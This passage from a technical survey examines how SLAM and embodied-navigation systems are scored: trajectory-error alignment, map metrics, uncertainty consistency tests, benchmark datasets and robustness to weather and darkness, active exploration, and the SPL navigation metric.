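The end-point error and the ATE rank the two heading errors in opposite orders. Geiger and colleagues consider the end-point error misleading because it depends so strongly on when the mistake happened. KITTI reduces this effect on long routes by measuring error over stretches that start at many different points.

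In these examples the whole error occurs in one place, but real runs usually have many small errors spread along the route. Sturm and colleagues found that ATE and RPE were strongly correlated in their experiments and often ranked results in the same order. The two measures are most likely to disagree when a system has one systematic fault, such as a wrong scale.

### How the settings change the score

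Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019) call the usual procedure "inherently problematic" because the examiner judges the estimate using an alignment calculated from that same estimate. They suggest averaging over all possible alignments, weighted by how well each fits, and expressing the error as a likelihood, which is how probable the estimate is given the reference and its uncertainty. The objection is sound in principle, but on a long, winding route, adjusting six or seven numbers can't remove much of the error in thousands of poses. The likelihood is also hard to calculate and has no units that a robot's user would recognise.

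Lee and Civera point out that because ATE squares the distances, a few wildly wrong poses can dominate both the alignment and the score. They simulated 100 camera positions inside a cube, added varying amounts of noise, and moved some cameras to random places in a cube ten times as wide. With only three such outliers, the ATE hardly changed when the noise in the other 97 positions did. Two systems that both lose track at the same difficult corner could therefore get almost the same ATE even if one is much more accurate everywhere else. Their alternative uses medians for the alignment and caps each error.

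In *Benchmarking SLAM*, Scaramuzza and Zhang complain that papers often leave out the settings: the type of alignment, the number of poses used for it, and whether the score covers every frame or only keyframes. Results with different settings are not directly comparable. They also describe a comparison of systems for flying robots, co-authored by Scaramuzza, that used similarity alignment although every system could measure scale with its inertial sensor. The ATE in that comparison would not have shown an error in scale. The Technical University of Munich's *Submission form for automatic evaluation of RGB-D SLAM results* also lets users enter a scale factor and a time offset for their own trajectory.

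The score also depends on when the system produced the poses. In the corridor example from the previous section, loop closure changed the estimated position of the far end from 10.2 metres to 9.84. A score based on the final trajectory uses 9.84, but the robot's estimate was 10.2 when it was there and had to steer. The earlier estimate is the relevant one for an agent that acts as it maps.

### Scoring the map

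If a reference map exists, the examiner can score the system's map directly. *A metric for evaluating 3D reconstruction and mapping performance* (2021) lists surface distance error alongside ATE and RPE as a common measure. The examiner can measure this error in either direction between the two maps. *Accuracy* is the average distance from each point on the estimated map to the nearest true surface, so it penalises surfaces that are in the wrong place or don't exist. *Completeness* is usually the share of the true surfaces that have an estimated point within some tolerance, such as 5 centimetres, so it penalises gaps. Neither score means much alone, because a map containing only one perfectly measured chair would score well on accuracy, and so would a map that filled the whole building with points on completeness.

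A common score for occupancy grids is *overlap*, the number of cells occupied in both maps divided by the number occupied in either. Suppose a wall is one cell thick and fills 100 cells, each 5 centimetres wide. A map that has 60 of those cells and no others is perfectly accurate but 60% complete, with an overlap of 0.6. A map that has the whole wall one cell too far back is only 5 centimetres out, but its overlap is zero. Overlap therefore penalises small position errors heavily when walls are thin, and cell size can determine the score.

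Pose data accurate enough to score a trajectory can be too inaccurate to provide a reference map. Sturm and colleagues expected their motion-capture system to have an orientation error of about 0.34° in the office recordings. That is acceptable for scoring a trajectory, but it displaces a surface 5 metres away by 3 centimetres, so they warn against using those poses to evaluate highly accurate 3D models. Wasenmüller, Meyer and Stricker solved this in their CoRBS benchmark by measuring the scene separately with a 3D scanner. *Overlap Displacement Error* proposes a measure between trajectory and map scores. It estimates how far pose errors push overlapping sensor readings apart, a displacement that produces double walls on a map.

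### Failed runs, blocked doorways and nameless objects

ATE covers only the poses that a system returned. If a program tracks the first 20 metres of a route accurately and then stops, its ATE can be lower than that of a program that drifted a little but finished the route. A program that returns no poses has no ATE, and a table of averages may leave its run out.

*VSLAM-LAB* (Fontan, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for running such comparisons, reports the number of frames each system estimated alongside its ATE. It also repeats each run, because most visual SLAM systems contain random steps and give a different answer each time. One of its plots counts the runs with an ATE below each threshold. This handles failures well, since a run without a trajectory is never counted and so lowers the curve.

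A complete run with a low error may still produce a map that is useless for a particular task. Sturm and colleagues point out that a small map error could stop a robot from working, and give the example of an obstacle in a doorway. Suppose the doorway is 80 centimetres wide, the robot is 60 centimetres wide, and the map has a single false occupied cell, 10 centimetres across, in the middle of the doorway. That leaves 35 centimetres on each side, so the robot will not plan a route through. If the map has 10,000 other occupied cells, all correct, its overlap score is still 0.9999. An examiner would have to ask for a route through the doorway to find this fault.

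The scores also don't measure whether a system identifies objects. A system that maps a refrigerator as an unlabelled block gets the same ATE, accuracy and completeness as one that labels it.

### Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

Many SLAM systems can report how uncertain their estimates are, usually as a covariance matrix. An estimate is *consistent* if its actual errors are about as large as the stated uncertainty predicts. ATE cannot test consistency. In the corridor example, dividing every variance by 100 would not change the corrected positions, because they depend only on the ratios between the variances. The ATE would be the same, but the reported standard deviations would be ten times too small.

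The chi-squared test compares the error with the stated uncertainty. If *x* is the true position, *x̂* the estimate and *C* its covariance matrix, the examiner calculates

*d*² = (*x̂* − *x*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x̂* − *x*)

If the coordinates are independent, we calculate *d*² by dividing each error by its stated standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. If the estimate is consistent and the errors are normally distributed, *d*² follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of coordinates. For two coordinates the average is 2, and 95% of values fall below 5.99.

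Suppose two robots' position estimates are each off by 30 centimetres in one direction and 10 in the other. The first robot reports a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, so its *d*² is 3² + 1² = 10, well above 5.99, which suggests overconfidence. The second reports 20 centimetres, so its *d*² is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, which is unremarkable. Their position errors are identical, but only the second robot's report would lead a planner to leave a wide margin.

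A single large *d*² might be bad luck, so the examiner should average it over repeated runs. Over 50 independent runs, the average for a consistent system should lie between about 1.5 and 2.6 in 95% of cases. A higher average indicates overconfidence, and a lower one indicates excessive caution, as with a robot that always reports an uncertainty of 5 metres and so never exceeds the limit in any single run. Successive poses within one run are not independent, because they share the same drift. The examiner should also measure the errors from a known starting pose, since a best-fit alignment would remove some of the error that the covariance is supposed to predict.

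Papers also use "chi-squared error" to mean the sum of squares left over after the back end has optimised the graph, which can be computed without ground truth. In the corridor it is 0.6²/0.30, or 1.2. Four measurements and three unknown positions leave one degree of freedom, for which the 95% limit is 3.84, so the measurements agree with one another about as well as expected from their variances. This is a useful check, but Sturm and colleagues warn that a low value does not guarantee a good map. If the robot had never recognised its starting point, the three odometry readings would have fitted three positions exactly, and the leftover error would have been zero even though the drift was uncorrected.

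### Did benchmarks displace the checking of uncertainty?

Sansoni and Tosetti (2025) argue in *The SLAM Confidence Trap* that researchers stopped checking whether their systems' uncertainty estimates were right because the field rewarded low trajectory error. In the Kalman filter era, papers drew the uncertainty as ellipses on the map. When graph methods arrived in the 1990s, their inventors admitted that the assumptions behind their covariances were hard to justify and used workable approximations. g2o, a popular software library from 2011, then let anyone optimise a graph by supplying an error function and a weight matrix (the Ω of the previous section) without checking where the weights came from. In 2012, benchmarks by Sturm et al. and Geiger et al. made ATE and RPE the standard measures of success, and consistency tests became rare.

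Sansoni and Tosetti warn that after accepting a false loop closure, a system may report high confidence in a wrong position, and away from the benchmark there is no reference trajectory to reveal the error. They want systems to compute their uncertainty in real time and examiners to score its consistency. This also matters for SLAM as a test of spatial competence, because someone who knows their way around a building can usually also tell when they are lost.

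The argument is convincing about what ATE misses but less convincing about what caused the shift away from reporting uncertainty. Its statistical evidence is a count of publications that mention certain terms, in which "optimisation" rises after 2010 and "uncertainty" declines in relative terms. This shows when the change happened, but not why. In the paper's history, the move away from covariances begins well before 2012. That history also includes a 2004 finding that Kalman filters become overconfident on realistic, nonlinear problems, so the uncertainty that older systems reported was often wrong. The opening example, aircraft misled by false satellite signals, concerns navigation systems that were not designed for SLAM benchmarks.

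The benchmarks' common error measures did make it possible to compare systems. Geiger and colleagues report that most outdoor datasets had no evaluation metric, that researchers did not agree on which to use, and that papers often gave only qualitative results. People commonly judged maps by looking for kinks and double walls. Sansoni and Tosetti themselves call the benchmarks invaluable for standardising comparisons.

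Researchers still score their systems with comparability in mind. *Evaluating ORB-SLAM 3 Performance Using a Photogrammetry-Based Reference Trajectory* (Galvão, Regner and colleagues, 2026) used a best-fit alignment from a standard tool called evo, partly so that other researchers could compare results directly. The scene also contained physical markers that could have tied the estimate's coordinate system to the reference's. Using them would have kept the alignment independent of the estimate, which would have addressed Zhang and Scaramuzza's objection.

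A results table could include uncertainty and still allow systems to be compared, by listing the average *d*² next to the ATE. But a system must first report an uncertainty worth testing. Equal weights like VGGT-SLAM's, or hand-set ones like F2SLAM's, can be good enough for an accurate trajectory without providing a reliable estimate of how large its error might be.

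## How well do specialised systems do now, and where do they fail?

The best SLAM programs now locate the camera to within three or four centimetres on a short, well-lit recording of an office, but many of the same programs are off by tens of metres, and a few by hundreds, on a drive of a few kilometres filmed with a single camera. These are absolute trajectory errors (ATE) on public datasets that researchers have used for over a decade. The error a paper reports therefore depends heavily on which dataset it uses.

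### What each dataset tests

TUM RGB-D, the benchmark of Sturm and colleagues, mainly tests precision at close range. Its 39 sequences were recorded in offices and an industrial hall with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures depth. Most are under three minutes long, so drift has little time to build up. KITTI, recorded from a car, tests drift over long distances. The car took only ten pictures a second, so the view changes a lot between frames, as Fontan and colleagues point out. EuRoC was recorded indoors by a small drone whose fast movements blur the images.

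TartanAir is simulated, so its designers could include weather and movements that would be hard to record, and its ground truth is exact, but its sensor readings are simulated too. ETH3D, recorded by hand in small scenes, includes near-darkness and sudden changes of lighting. Its organisers publish the ground truth for 56 recordings and withhold it for 35. With public ground truth, researchers can calculate a program's error and keep adjusting the program until the error falls, but it may then do well only on those recordings. Withholding the ground truth makes this much harder.

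The 4Seasons dataset covers 350 kilometres of driving in different weather, light and times of year. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) used it to check whether artificial bad weather has the same effect as real bad weather. The dataset's ground truth combines data from cameras, inertial sensors and satellite positioning. It is not accurate to within ten centimetres, but it is accurate enough to detect errors of several metres.

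The Hilti challenge takes place on construction sites, where bare walls and long corridors offer few features to track. Someone carries five cameras, an inertial sensor and a laser scanner past points that surveyors have measured to the millimetre. In the 2022 edition, after a rigid alignment, each surveyed point earned up to ten marks, with ten for an error below 1 centimetre and none for an error above 10 centimetres (*Tightly-Coupled LiDAR-Visual-Inertial SLAM and Large-Scale Volumetric Occupancy Mapping*, 2024). *GeoFlow-SLAM++* (Feng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used six of these recordings to compare a system that has only cameras and an inertial sensor with systems that also have the laser.

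A newer dataset, LaMAria, tests SLAM programs on ordinary human movement. Krishnan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale*, had people walk around Zurich wearing glasses fitted with cameras and inertial sensors. The walkers did not know what is difficult for SLAM programs, so they had no reason to move carefully.

| Dataset | Setting | Sensors | Ground truth | Recent result | Reported by |
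|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUM RGB-D | Hand-held, offices | Colour and depth camera | Motion capture | MASt3R-SLAM, colour images only: 3.0 cm | Mandal and colleagues |
| KITTI | Car, up to several km | Stereo cameras, laser scanner | Satellite and inertial | ORB-SLAM2, one camera: median 8.2 m, worst 518 m | Thomas and colleagues |
| EuRoC | Drone, indoors | Stereo cameras, inertial | Motion capture or laser tracker | ORB-SLAM3: 4.3 cm; GeoFlow-SLAM++: 5.0 cm (one camera and inertial) | Feng and colleagues |
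| TartanAir | Simulated, varied scenes | Cameras, depth, laser scanner | Exact | DROID-SLAM recovered the path in a sequence with strong camera motion | Fontan and colleagues |
| ETH3D | Hand-held, small scenes | Cameras, depth, inertial | Mostly motion capture, partly hidden | MASt3R-SLAM beat DROID-SLAM in changing light | Fontan and colleagues |
| 4Seasons | Car, all weathers | Stereo cameras, inertial, satellite | Fusion of the same sensors | DROID-SLAM 16.4 m better than DPVO in rain, 10.9 m worse in the evening | Thomas and colleagues |
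| Hilti 2022 | Hand-held, construction sites | Five cameras, inertial, laser scanner | Surveyed points | 4.7 cm with the laser, 5.8 cm without | Feng and colleagues |
| LaMAria | Glasses, city centre | Cameras, inertial, satellite | Surveyed points | Short routes: 28 out of 100 for the best academic system, 91 for a commercial one | Krishnan and colleagues |

Newer systems are not always better. On EuRoC, ORB-SLAM3, from 2020, has a slightly lower average error than the 2026 system. Fontan and colleagues sorted 20 recordings from 12 datasets by difficulty and found that the best system varied with it. On easy recordings, the hand-designed ORB-SLAM2 performed about as well as the learned systems, and it beat DROID-SLAM and MASt3R-SLAM on a KITTI drive. On difficult recordings, with blur or very little light, ORB-SLAM2 and DPVO failed badly and DROID-SLAM did best. On extreme recordings, where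 people fill much of the picture or the walls have almost no texture, MASt3R-SLAM did better than DROID-SLAM.

### Clean images and corrupted ones

*Failure or Drift?*, from August 2026, compares ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, each using a single camera and no retraining. Thomas and colleagues first tested the systems on eleven clean KITTI recordings, and all three returned a trajectory every time. ORB-SLAM2 had the lowest median error at 8.2 metres, compared with 64.9 for DPVO and 82.0 for DROID-SLAM. But on sequence 01, a highway drive of about two and a half kilometres, ORB-SLAM2 had an error of 518 metres, and DPVO did far better than DROID-SLAM.

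A single bad drive like this can dominate an average. Mandal and colleagues list a similar error of 508 metres for ORB-SLAM2 on the same drive, sequence 01. ORB-SLAM2's mean error over all eleven drives is 54.8 metres, but it would be 9.5 metres without sequence 01.

For the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues made 115 corrupted copies of sequence 00, so that the route, the camera's calibration and the ground truth stayed the same while the images changed. They used three families of corruption, each at five levels of severity:

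- *Image-space* corruptions (65 copies) alter the picture without regard to how far away anything in it is. They include noise, blur, compression and changes of brightness.
- *Geometry-aware* corruptions (35 copies) use the depth or physical structure of the scene where it matters. Fog, for example, hides distant buildings more than nearby ones.
- *Compound* corruptions (15 copies) combine two effects, such as rain and a change of contrast.

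ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable trajectory in only 62 of 101 recorded attempts. It returned none with snow or with either of two kinds of random pixel noise, at any severity tried, but did much better with compression and changes of brightness. The two learned systems returned a trajectory every time, but under geometry-aware and compound corruptions it was often more than 100 metres off. A robot can stop or switch to another sensor if its program detects that it has lost track, but it may keep driving if the program continues to report wrong positions. DPVO and DROID-SLAM attach a confidence weight to each image match, but nobody has trained those weights to indicate whether the whole trajectory is right.

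It is less clear how much of the drift the corruptions caused. Mandal and colleagues list an error of 92 metres for DROID-SLAM on the clean version of sequence 00. Thomas and colleagues measured 112 metres under the lightest artificial rain and 88 metres under the heaviest, which is slightly better than the clean result in the other paper. Most of the error may come from following a long route with one camera. Loop closure greatly reduces this error. DPV-SLAM, which extends DPVO, is 113 metres out on the clean drive with one of its loop-closing mechanisms and 8 metres out with both.

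The type of corruption also affected which learned system had the lower error. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons using image-space corruptions, such as brightness, noise and blur. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons using geometry-aware corruptions, such as fog and rain, and in 14 of 15 using compound ones.

A likely reason is that the two families of corruption remove different information. Fog hides the far part of a scene, so a system has to rely on the near part. DROID-SLAM's dense matching gives it more information to use there than DPVO's sparse patches do, and its global adjustment can correct small biases that would build up in DPVO. This account explains DROID-SLAM's advantage in fog better than it explains DPVO's advantage in changed brightness. Thomas and colleagues present it only as consistent with their results, since they did not test it by removing components.

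They then compared the compound corruptions with real drives from 4Seasons. In the table, a positive number means that DROID-SLAM had the lower error.

| Real condition | Artificial substitute | DROID-SLAM's lead, artificial (m) | DROID-SLAM's lead, real (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | +18.0 | +16.4 |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and contrast | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | +5.5 | −10.9 |

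The tests in artificial weather correctly predicted which system would do better on the real drives in two cases out of three. This is weak evidence that such tests predict real performance, because coin tosses would get at least two out of three right half the time. DROID-SLAM did better in all three artificial conditions, so simply predicting DROID-SLAM every time would have been equally accurate. The real drives also followed different routes from the artificial ones, and each result comes from a single run of programs whose output can vary between runs.

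The result from the evening drive is still a useful warning, if repeated runs give the same result. Real evenings have headlights, uneven lighting, sensor noise and a camera that keeps adjusting its exposure, and a uniform change in brightness reproduces none of these.

### Searching for the point of failure

A severity of "three out of five" means little to someone deciding whether a robot can go out in fog. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, express severity in physical units, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour. Their software adds the disturbance to existing recordings. For fog it uses a standard formula for the share of an object's light that reaches the camera:

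*t* = exp(−3.912 *d* / *V*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *V* is the visibility. The rest of the pixel's brightness comes from the fog. With a visibility of 50 metres, 46% of the light from a wall 10 metres away gets through, but only 2% from a wall 50 metres away.

The software can also search for the severity at which a system fails. The user sets an error limit, such as an ATE of 1.5 metres, and a range of severities to search. The software tests both ends of the range, then the midpoint, and keeps whichever half has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. It repeats this until the interval is narrow enough. For ORB-SLAM3 on a KITTI drive that the software had turned into a foggy night, the search took eight trials, while a step-by-step sweep would have needed 37.

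ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 0.30 metres to 28 metres, a 93-fold increase, when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21 metres. By the formula, that drop in visibility reduces the share of light arriving from a wall 10 metres away only from about 20% to 16%. A second search found a similarly sudden failure in Photo-SLAM, another mapping system, on an EuRoC recording. Its error was 22 centimetres with 45% of the frames deleted, but at 47% it lost track of its position altogether.

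The search is based on the assumption that a system that starts to fail will keep failing as conditions get worse. Thomas and colleagues found that DROID-SLAM's error fell as the artificial rain got heavier, which gives reason to doubt this. If a system's error rises and falls as conditions worsen, it could have several boundaries between working and failing, and the search would report only one. A test that supports a safety decision should therefore include trials well inside the range that is supposed to be safe.

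Hefny and colleagues tested seven systems, three of them outdoors. ORB-SLAM3 was the most stable of those three, whereas its close relative ORB-SLAM2 often returned nothing in *Failure or Drift?*. In extreme rain of 200 millimetres an hour, ORB-SLAM3's error rose by only 31%, from 13 to 17 centimetres, while the error of GigaSLAM, a learned system, nearly tripled. But ORB-SLAM3 had two cameras and its rivals had one, and the test used only 200 frames, about 20 seconds of driving. The ORB-SLAM2 runs used one camera on a route of several kilometres, so neither result shows how ORB-SLAM copes with rain in general.

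Percentage increases in error can also mislead. On an indoor TUM recording, a simulated cracked lens raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 1 centimetre to 17, while DROID-SLAM's stayed at about 11. DROID-SLAM looks robust here partly because its error on the clean recording was already about ten times as large as ORB-SLAM3's. Yet Mandal and colleagues list DROID-SLAM's error on the same clean recording as only 1.2 centimetres, so the two teams must have run or scored the program differently.

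### Ordinary movement and darkness

Krishnan and colleagues tested how much good results on the usual datasets depend on careful movement. They mounted glasses with cameras on a platform and moved it smoothly, then faster and in more complicated ways, and finally had people wear the glasses. DPVO's errors were between 16 and 28 centimetres with smooth movement and between 29 and 42 metres when people wore the glasses. ORB-SLAM3, using one camera and an inertial sensor, had errors below half a metre with smooth movement but lost track in two recordings out of three when people wore the glasses. Errors mostly grew at each step as the movement became more natural, though the surroundings and lengths of the recordings may have differed too.

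The main set has 63 recordings that average 1.5 kilometres. A system can earn up to 100 marks at each surveyed point, with 60 for an error of 1 metre and none for 10 metres or more. The best academic system scored 28 on short routes and 14 on long ones, while Meta's commercial system for its glasses scored 91 and 71. Meta's system processes the whole recording afterwards, so it can use later images to correct earlier positions. It also keeps recalibrating the cameras, whose focal length changes slightly over a long walk. Several of the researchers work for Meta, but the surveyed points are independent of Meta's software, so the gap is probably real.

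Even Meta's system placed only about half of the surveyed points within a metre on trams and funiculars. Inside a moving tram, most of the camera's view is stationary relative to the wearer, while the inertial sensor registers the tram's acceleration. The program has to determine which of the two reflects movement through the city, something a passenger generally knows without thinking.

Darkness affected some systems much more than others. ORB-SLAM3 scored only 6 on the low-light recordings. OpenVINS, which combined two cameras with an inertial sensor, scored 17, about the same as on medium-length routes in normal light. Meta's system scored 84, so the recordings contained enough information for good tracking, at least for a system that could use all the sensors and the whole recording.

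In July 2026, other researchers ran six systems on five LaMAria recordings of varying difficulty and illumination. Kimera-VIO, which uses an inertial sensor, tracked all five and had the lowest relative pose error, but its absolute error grew steadily because it has no loop closure. DPVO and DPV-SLAM kept producing positions in low light, but those positions were off by about 100 metres. ORB-SLAM3, OpenVINS and DSO failed or drifted wildly on most of the harder and darker recordings. The researchers concluded that stable tracking in low light requires both inertial sensing and global optimisation. The results support the need for inertial sensing fairly well, but Kimera-VIO tracked most steadily without loop closure, so global optimisation seems to matter more for correcting drift than for keeping track.

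In September 2026, *Noctif3R* still described real-time mapping in very dark scenes as an open gap for systems that use a single camera and a network that predicts geometry directly.

### Is SLAM solved?

Roboticists have argued for years about whether SLAM is solved. In 2016, Cadena and colleagues wrote that the question makes sense only for a particular combination of robot, environment and required performance. They considered SLAM largely solved for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner mapping one floor of a building to within 10 centimetres. They also called camera-based SLAM on slow robots, such as Mars rovers and household robots, a mature field. They thought fast movement, surroundings full of moving objects and very strict performance requirements still needed fundamental research.

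The case for "solved" has become stronger since then. Researchers now trust laser-based SLAM enough to use it as the ground truth for other systems. In *Hilti-Trimble-Oxford Dataset*, Centanni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed a laser scanner to a 360-degree camera and recorded thirty sequences on seven floors of a building under construction. They then used the laser system's trajectory to score systems that used only the camera and an inertial sensor. Camera-based systems have also become nearly as accurate as laser-based ones in some places. On the Hilti recordings in the table, the camera-based GeoFlow-SLAM++ had an average error about a centimetre larger than that of the best laser-assisted system. It also finished all six recordings, while two of the five laser-assisted systems did not.

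It is fair to say that a robot or hand-held device with a laser, or with several cameras and an inertial sensor, can map a building and track its own position in it when the building is reasonably well lit and little inside is moving. It also helps if the device's movement is moderate and an expert has set up the program.

SLAM is not yet solved for a single camera over several kilometres, for academic systems on a walking person's head, or for cameras inside moving vehicles. It also falls short of the standard that Cadena and colleagues set for the field's next stage, in which a system would run for long periods in many kinds of environment, rarely fail, and adjust its own settings. A related problem also remains open. With the 2026 construction data, Centanni and colleagues also asked teams to locate the camera on the building's floor plan, a task similar to finding yourself on a wall map,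 and errors were higher than in SLAM.

People who disagree about whether SLAM is solved often have different robots in mind, and both sides can be right. Scores in a test of spatial competence likewise depend on the combination of system, sensors, place and movement. An examiner could make ORB-SLAM3 look excellent or hopeless by changing the visibility by three metres. To compare a SLAM program with a general-purpose model, the examiner should give both the same images under the same conditions, and vary those conditions before drawing any conclusion about ability.

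A system can fail in fog or darkness because the images contain too little information, rather than because it lacks spatial competence. The simplest evidence that the images contained enough information is that another system succeeds with them. For example, DROID-SLAM did not break down on the harder recordings where ORB-SLAM2 did, so ORB-SLAM2 missed information it could have used. Even then, the fault may lie in recognising features rather than in combining them into a layout.

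A SLAM system's score also depends on the people who set it up. Krishnan and colleagues tuned each system's settings on their own data, often with help from its developers. Even with this advantage, the systems did badly. Cadena and colleagues complained of a "curse of manual tuning", meaning that SLAM systems work well only after experts have adjusted them. A person who walks into an unfamiliar building gets no such help, so the fairest comparison would use settings that experts fixed before seeing the building.

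## How is mapping tested when the agent chooses its own moves?

A SLAM program that processes a recording can use only the views the camera operator collected. An embodied agent collects its own, so it must decide where to look, when to return to a place it has already seen, and when to stop. Its score depends on those decisions as well as on how accurately it estimates its pose.

### Exploring an unknown building

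Early exploring robots went to random places or needed a person to direct them, as Placed, Strader and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*. In 1997 Yamauchi introduced *frontier exploration*, which is still the most common method. A frontier is a boundary between space that the robot knows to be free and space that it has not yet seen. The robot repeats these steps:

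1. Update an occupancy grid with the latest sensor readings.
2. Find the free cells that border on unseen cells, and group neighbouring ones into frontiers.
3. Choose a frontier, in the simplest version the nearest.
4. Plan a path to it through free cells and drive there.
5. Start again, until there is no frontier left that the robot can reach.

This procedure treats the robot's pose as exact, whereas *active SLAM* takes drift into account. The robot first lists places to go, including frontiers and places it has already visited where it might close a loop. For each one, it estimates the time or energy the trip would take and how much the trip would reduce its uncertainty about the map and its own pose. It then makes the best trip and draws up a new list.

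The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. A grid cell with probability *p* of being occupied has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. That is 1 bit for an unseen cell, where *p* is 0.5, and 0.29 bits for a cell that is 95% certain to be free. A pose on a flat floor with covariance matrix *C* has an entropy of ½ log₂[(2πe)³ det *C*].

Suppose a robot can either enter an unseen room of 20 square metres or go back and close a loop. If the map's cells are 10 centimetres wide, the room has 2,000 of them, and seeing it would remove about 1,400 bits of map entropy. Closing the loop might halve the standard deviation of all three pose coordinates, which would divide the determinant of the pose covariance by 64 and remove only 3 bits of pose entropy. A robot that simply added the two entropies would almost never go back, so designers have to weight them, often by hand.

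Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN*, avoid adding them. Their drone scores each possible tour separately for speed and for accuracy, and the user sets a priority between 0 (speed) and 1 (accuracy). They compared it in simulation with FALCON, a planner that assumes perfect knowledge of position. These are averages over ten flights through a set of corridors:

| Planner | Time (s) | Distance flown (m) | ATE (m) |
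|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 74.8 | 78.1 | 0.43 |
| RAVEN, priority 0 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 0.29 |
| RAVEN, priority 0.5 | 109.8 | 99.4 | 0.13 |
| RAVEN, priority 1 | 160.6 | 142.3 | 0.08 |

Raising the priority from 0 to 0.5 adds 21 seconds and reduces the error by 16 centimetres. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 51 seconds and reduces the error by only 5 centimetres more. RAVEN also favours routes and viewing directions with many visual features to track. When Chen and colleagues switched off that preference in a simulated warehouse, the error rose by between 13% and 64%, while flight time fell by at most about 4%.

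All of these flights used the same SLAM program, so the fivefold difference in ATE came from how the drone flew. An active agent's ATE therefore measures both its choice of route and its pose estimation, so it is not comparable with the ATE of a program that processed somebody else's recording.

Agents can also learn when to revisit explored areas. In *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM* (2026), an agent whose reward accounted for pose uncertainty began to do so after about four hours of training on a laptop.

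Deciding when to stop is less well understood. Placed and colleagues list 24 representative active SLAM systems and give no stopping criterion for 13 of them. Another nine stop when time runs out or they have covered enough of the area. Neither rule requires the robot to judge whether its map is accurate.

### What the simulated tasks give away

Most tests of embodied agents score whether the agent reaches a goal and do not score a map. They usually run in a simulator such as Habitat, which renders scans of real buildings. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written by a working group on evaluation, defined the standard tasks. In *PointGoal* the agent must go to given coordinates, and in *ObjectGoal* it must find any object of a given kind, such as a refrigerator. In a third kind of task, *instruction following*, the agent must follow a route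 described in ordinary language. A common benchmark for this is R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments).

| Task | What the agent gets for free | What it still has to do | Usual success radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | Exact position and heading, and the goal's coordinates | Avoid obstacles and back out of dead ends | 0.2 m |
| ObjectGoal | Exact position and heading, and usually depth | Search, and recognise the object | 1 m |
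| Instruction following | The route, in words; for some methods also odometry, depth or a panoramic view | Recognise landmarks, keep track of progress | 3 m |

The most valuable of these aids is the position sensor, which Habitat calls "GPS+Compass". *Stubborn* (2022), for example, describes an ObjectGoal agent that receives its location and orientation relative to its starting point throughout. Such an agent has no drift to correct and doesn't need loop closure, so it only has to map from known poses. No indoor sensor of this kind exists. Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to state when a method assumes perfect odometry or positioning, and some papers now do so in their tables. *GlanceNav* (2026) marks which of the instruction-following methods it compares use odometry, depth or panoramas.

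Anderson and colleagues also recommended requiring the agent to signal that it has finished, because otherwise it could succeed by wandering past the goal without recognising it.

### SPL

Anderson and colleagues proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL) as the main score. For each episode, write *S* for success (1 or 0), *l* for the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *p* for the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the mean over all episodes of

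*S* × *l* / max(*p*, *l*)

Take three episodes that each have a shortest path of 10 metres. In the first, the agent succeeds after 12.5 metres and scores 10/12.5, or 0.8. In the second, it succeeds after 20 metres and scores 0.5. In the third, it fails and scores 0. The success rate is 67%, and the SPL is 1.3/3, or 0.43.

An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. Papers should therefore report the success rate too. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists further faults in SPL. Turning on the spot does not lower the score, although it takes a real robot time. A detour of a few metres lowers the score much more on a short route than on a long one, so scores from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable.

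SPL also penalises agents for having to search. *StopWatch* (2026) points out that the shortest path to a refrigerator is available only to someone who already knows where it is, and proposes replacing *l* with the distance that a frontier-exploring expert travels in the same episode. If the expert needed 25 metres, the agent that took 20 metres in the example above would score 1 instead of 0.5, which seems a fairer measure of its search.

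When an agent has to work out its own position, a single score may not show which skill failed. An agent that drives 9 metres straight towards a goal 10 metres away, then stops because it wrongly believes it has arrived, gets an SPL of zero. *Soft-SPL* replaces *S* with the share of the distance covered, so the same agent gets 0.9. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) therefore uses SPL to measure self-localisation and Soft-SPL to measure the navigation policy.

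### Classical and learned agents

In 2019 it was unclear whether an agent trained from scratch could compete with a conventional robot program built around SLAM. Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2019), in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments*, ran both on PointGoal. Their classical agent used ORB-SLAM2 to find its pose, drew an obstacle map, planned a path and followed it. Their learned agent was a neural network that went directly from images to moves, after 5 million steps of practice. Both always received the distance and direction to the goal. These are their SPL scores, in per cent, in scanned buildings:

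| Further input | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 27.7 |
| Colour images | 4.7 | 37.4 |
| Colour and depth | 70.2 | 45.5 |
| Colour, depth and exact pose | 78.8 | not tested |
| Colour, depth, exact pose and map | 85.1 | not tested |

A person using only small colour images scored 86.7. The classical agent won easily with depth but nearly always failed with colour alone, because ORB-SLAM2 kept losing track when the agent turned on the spot, and the agent spent its time restarting it.

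In the first row, a classical agent with no camera, which just headed for the goal, scored 40.9, more than the learned agent did with colour images. Many PointGoal episodes evidently require very little knowledge of the building. Mishkin and colleagues acknowledged that the learned agent may have done poorly because its training was short. Within about a year, agents trained on billions of frames were reaching coordinates in unfamiliar simulated homes almost perfectly, though with the position sensor.

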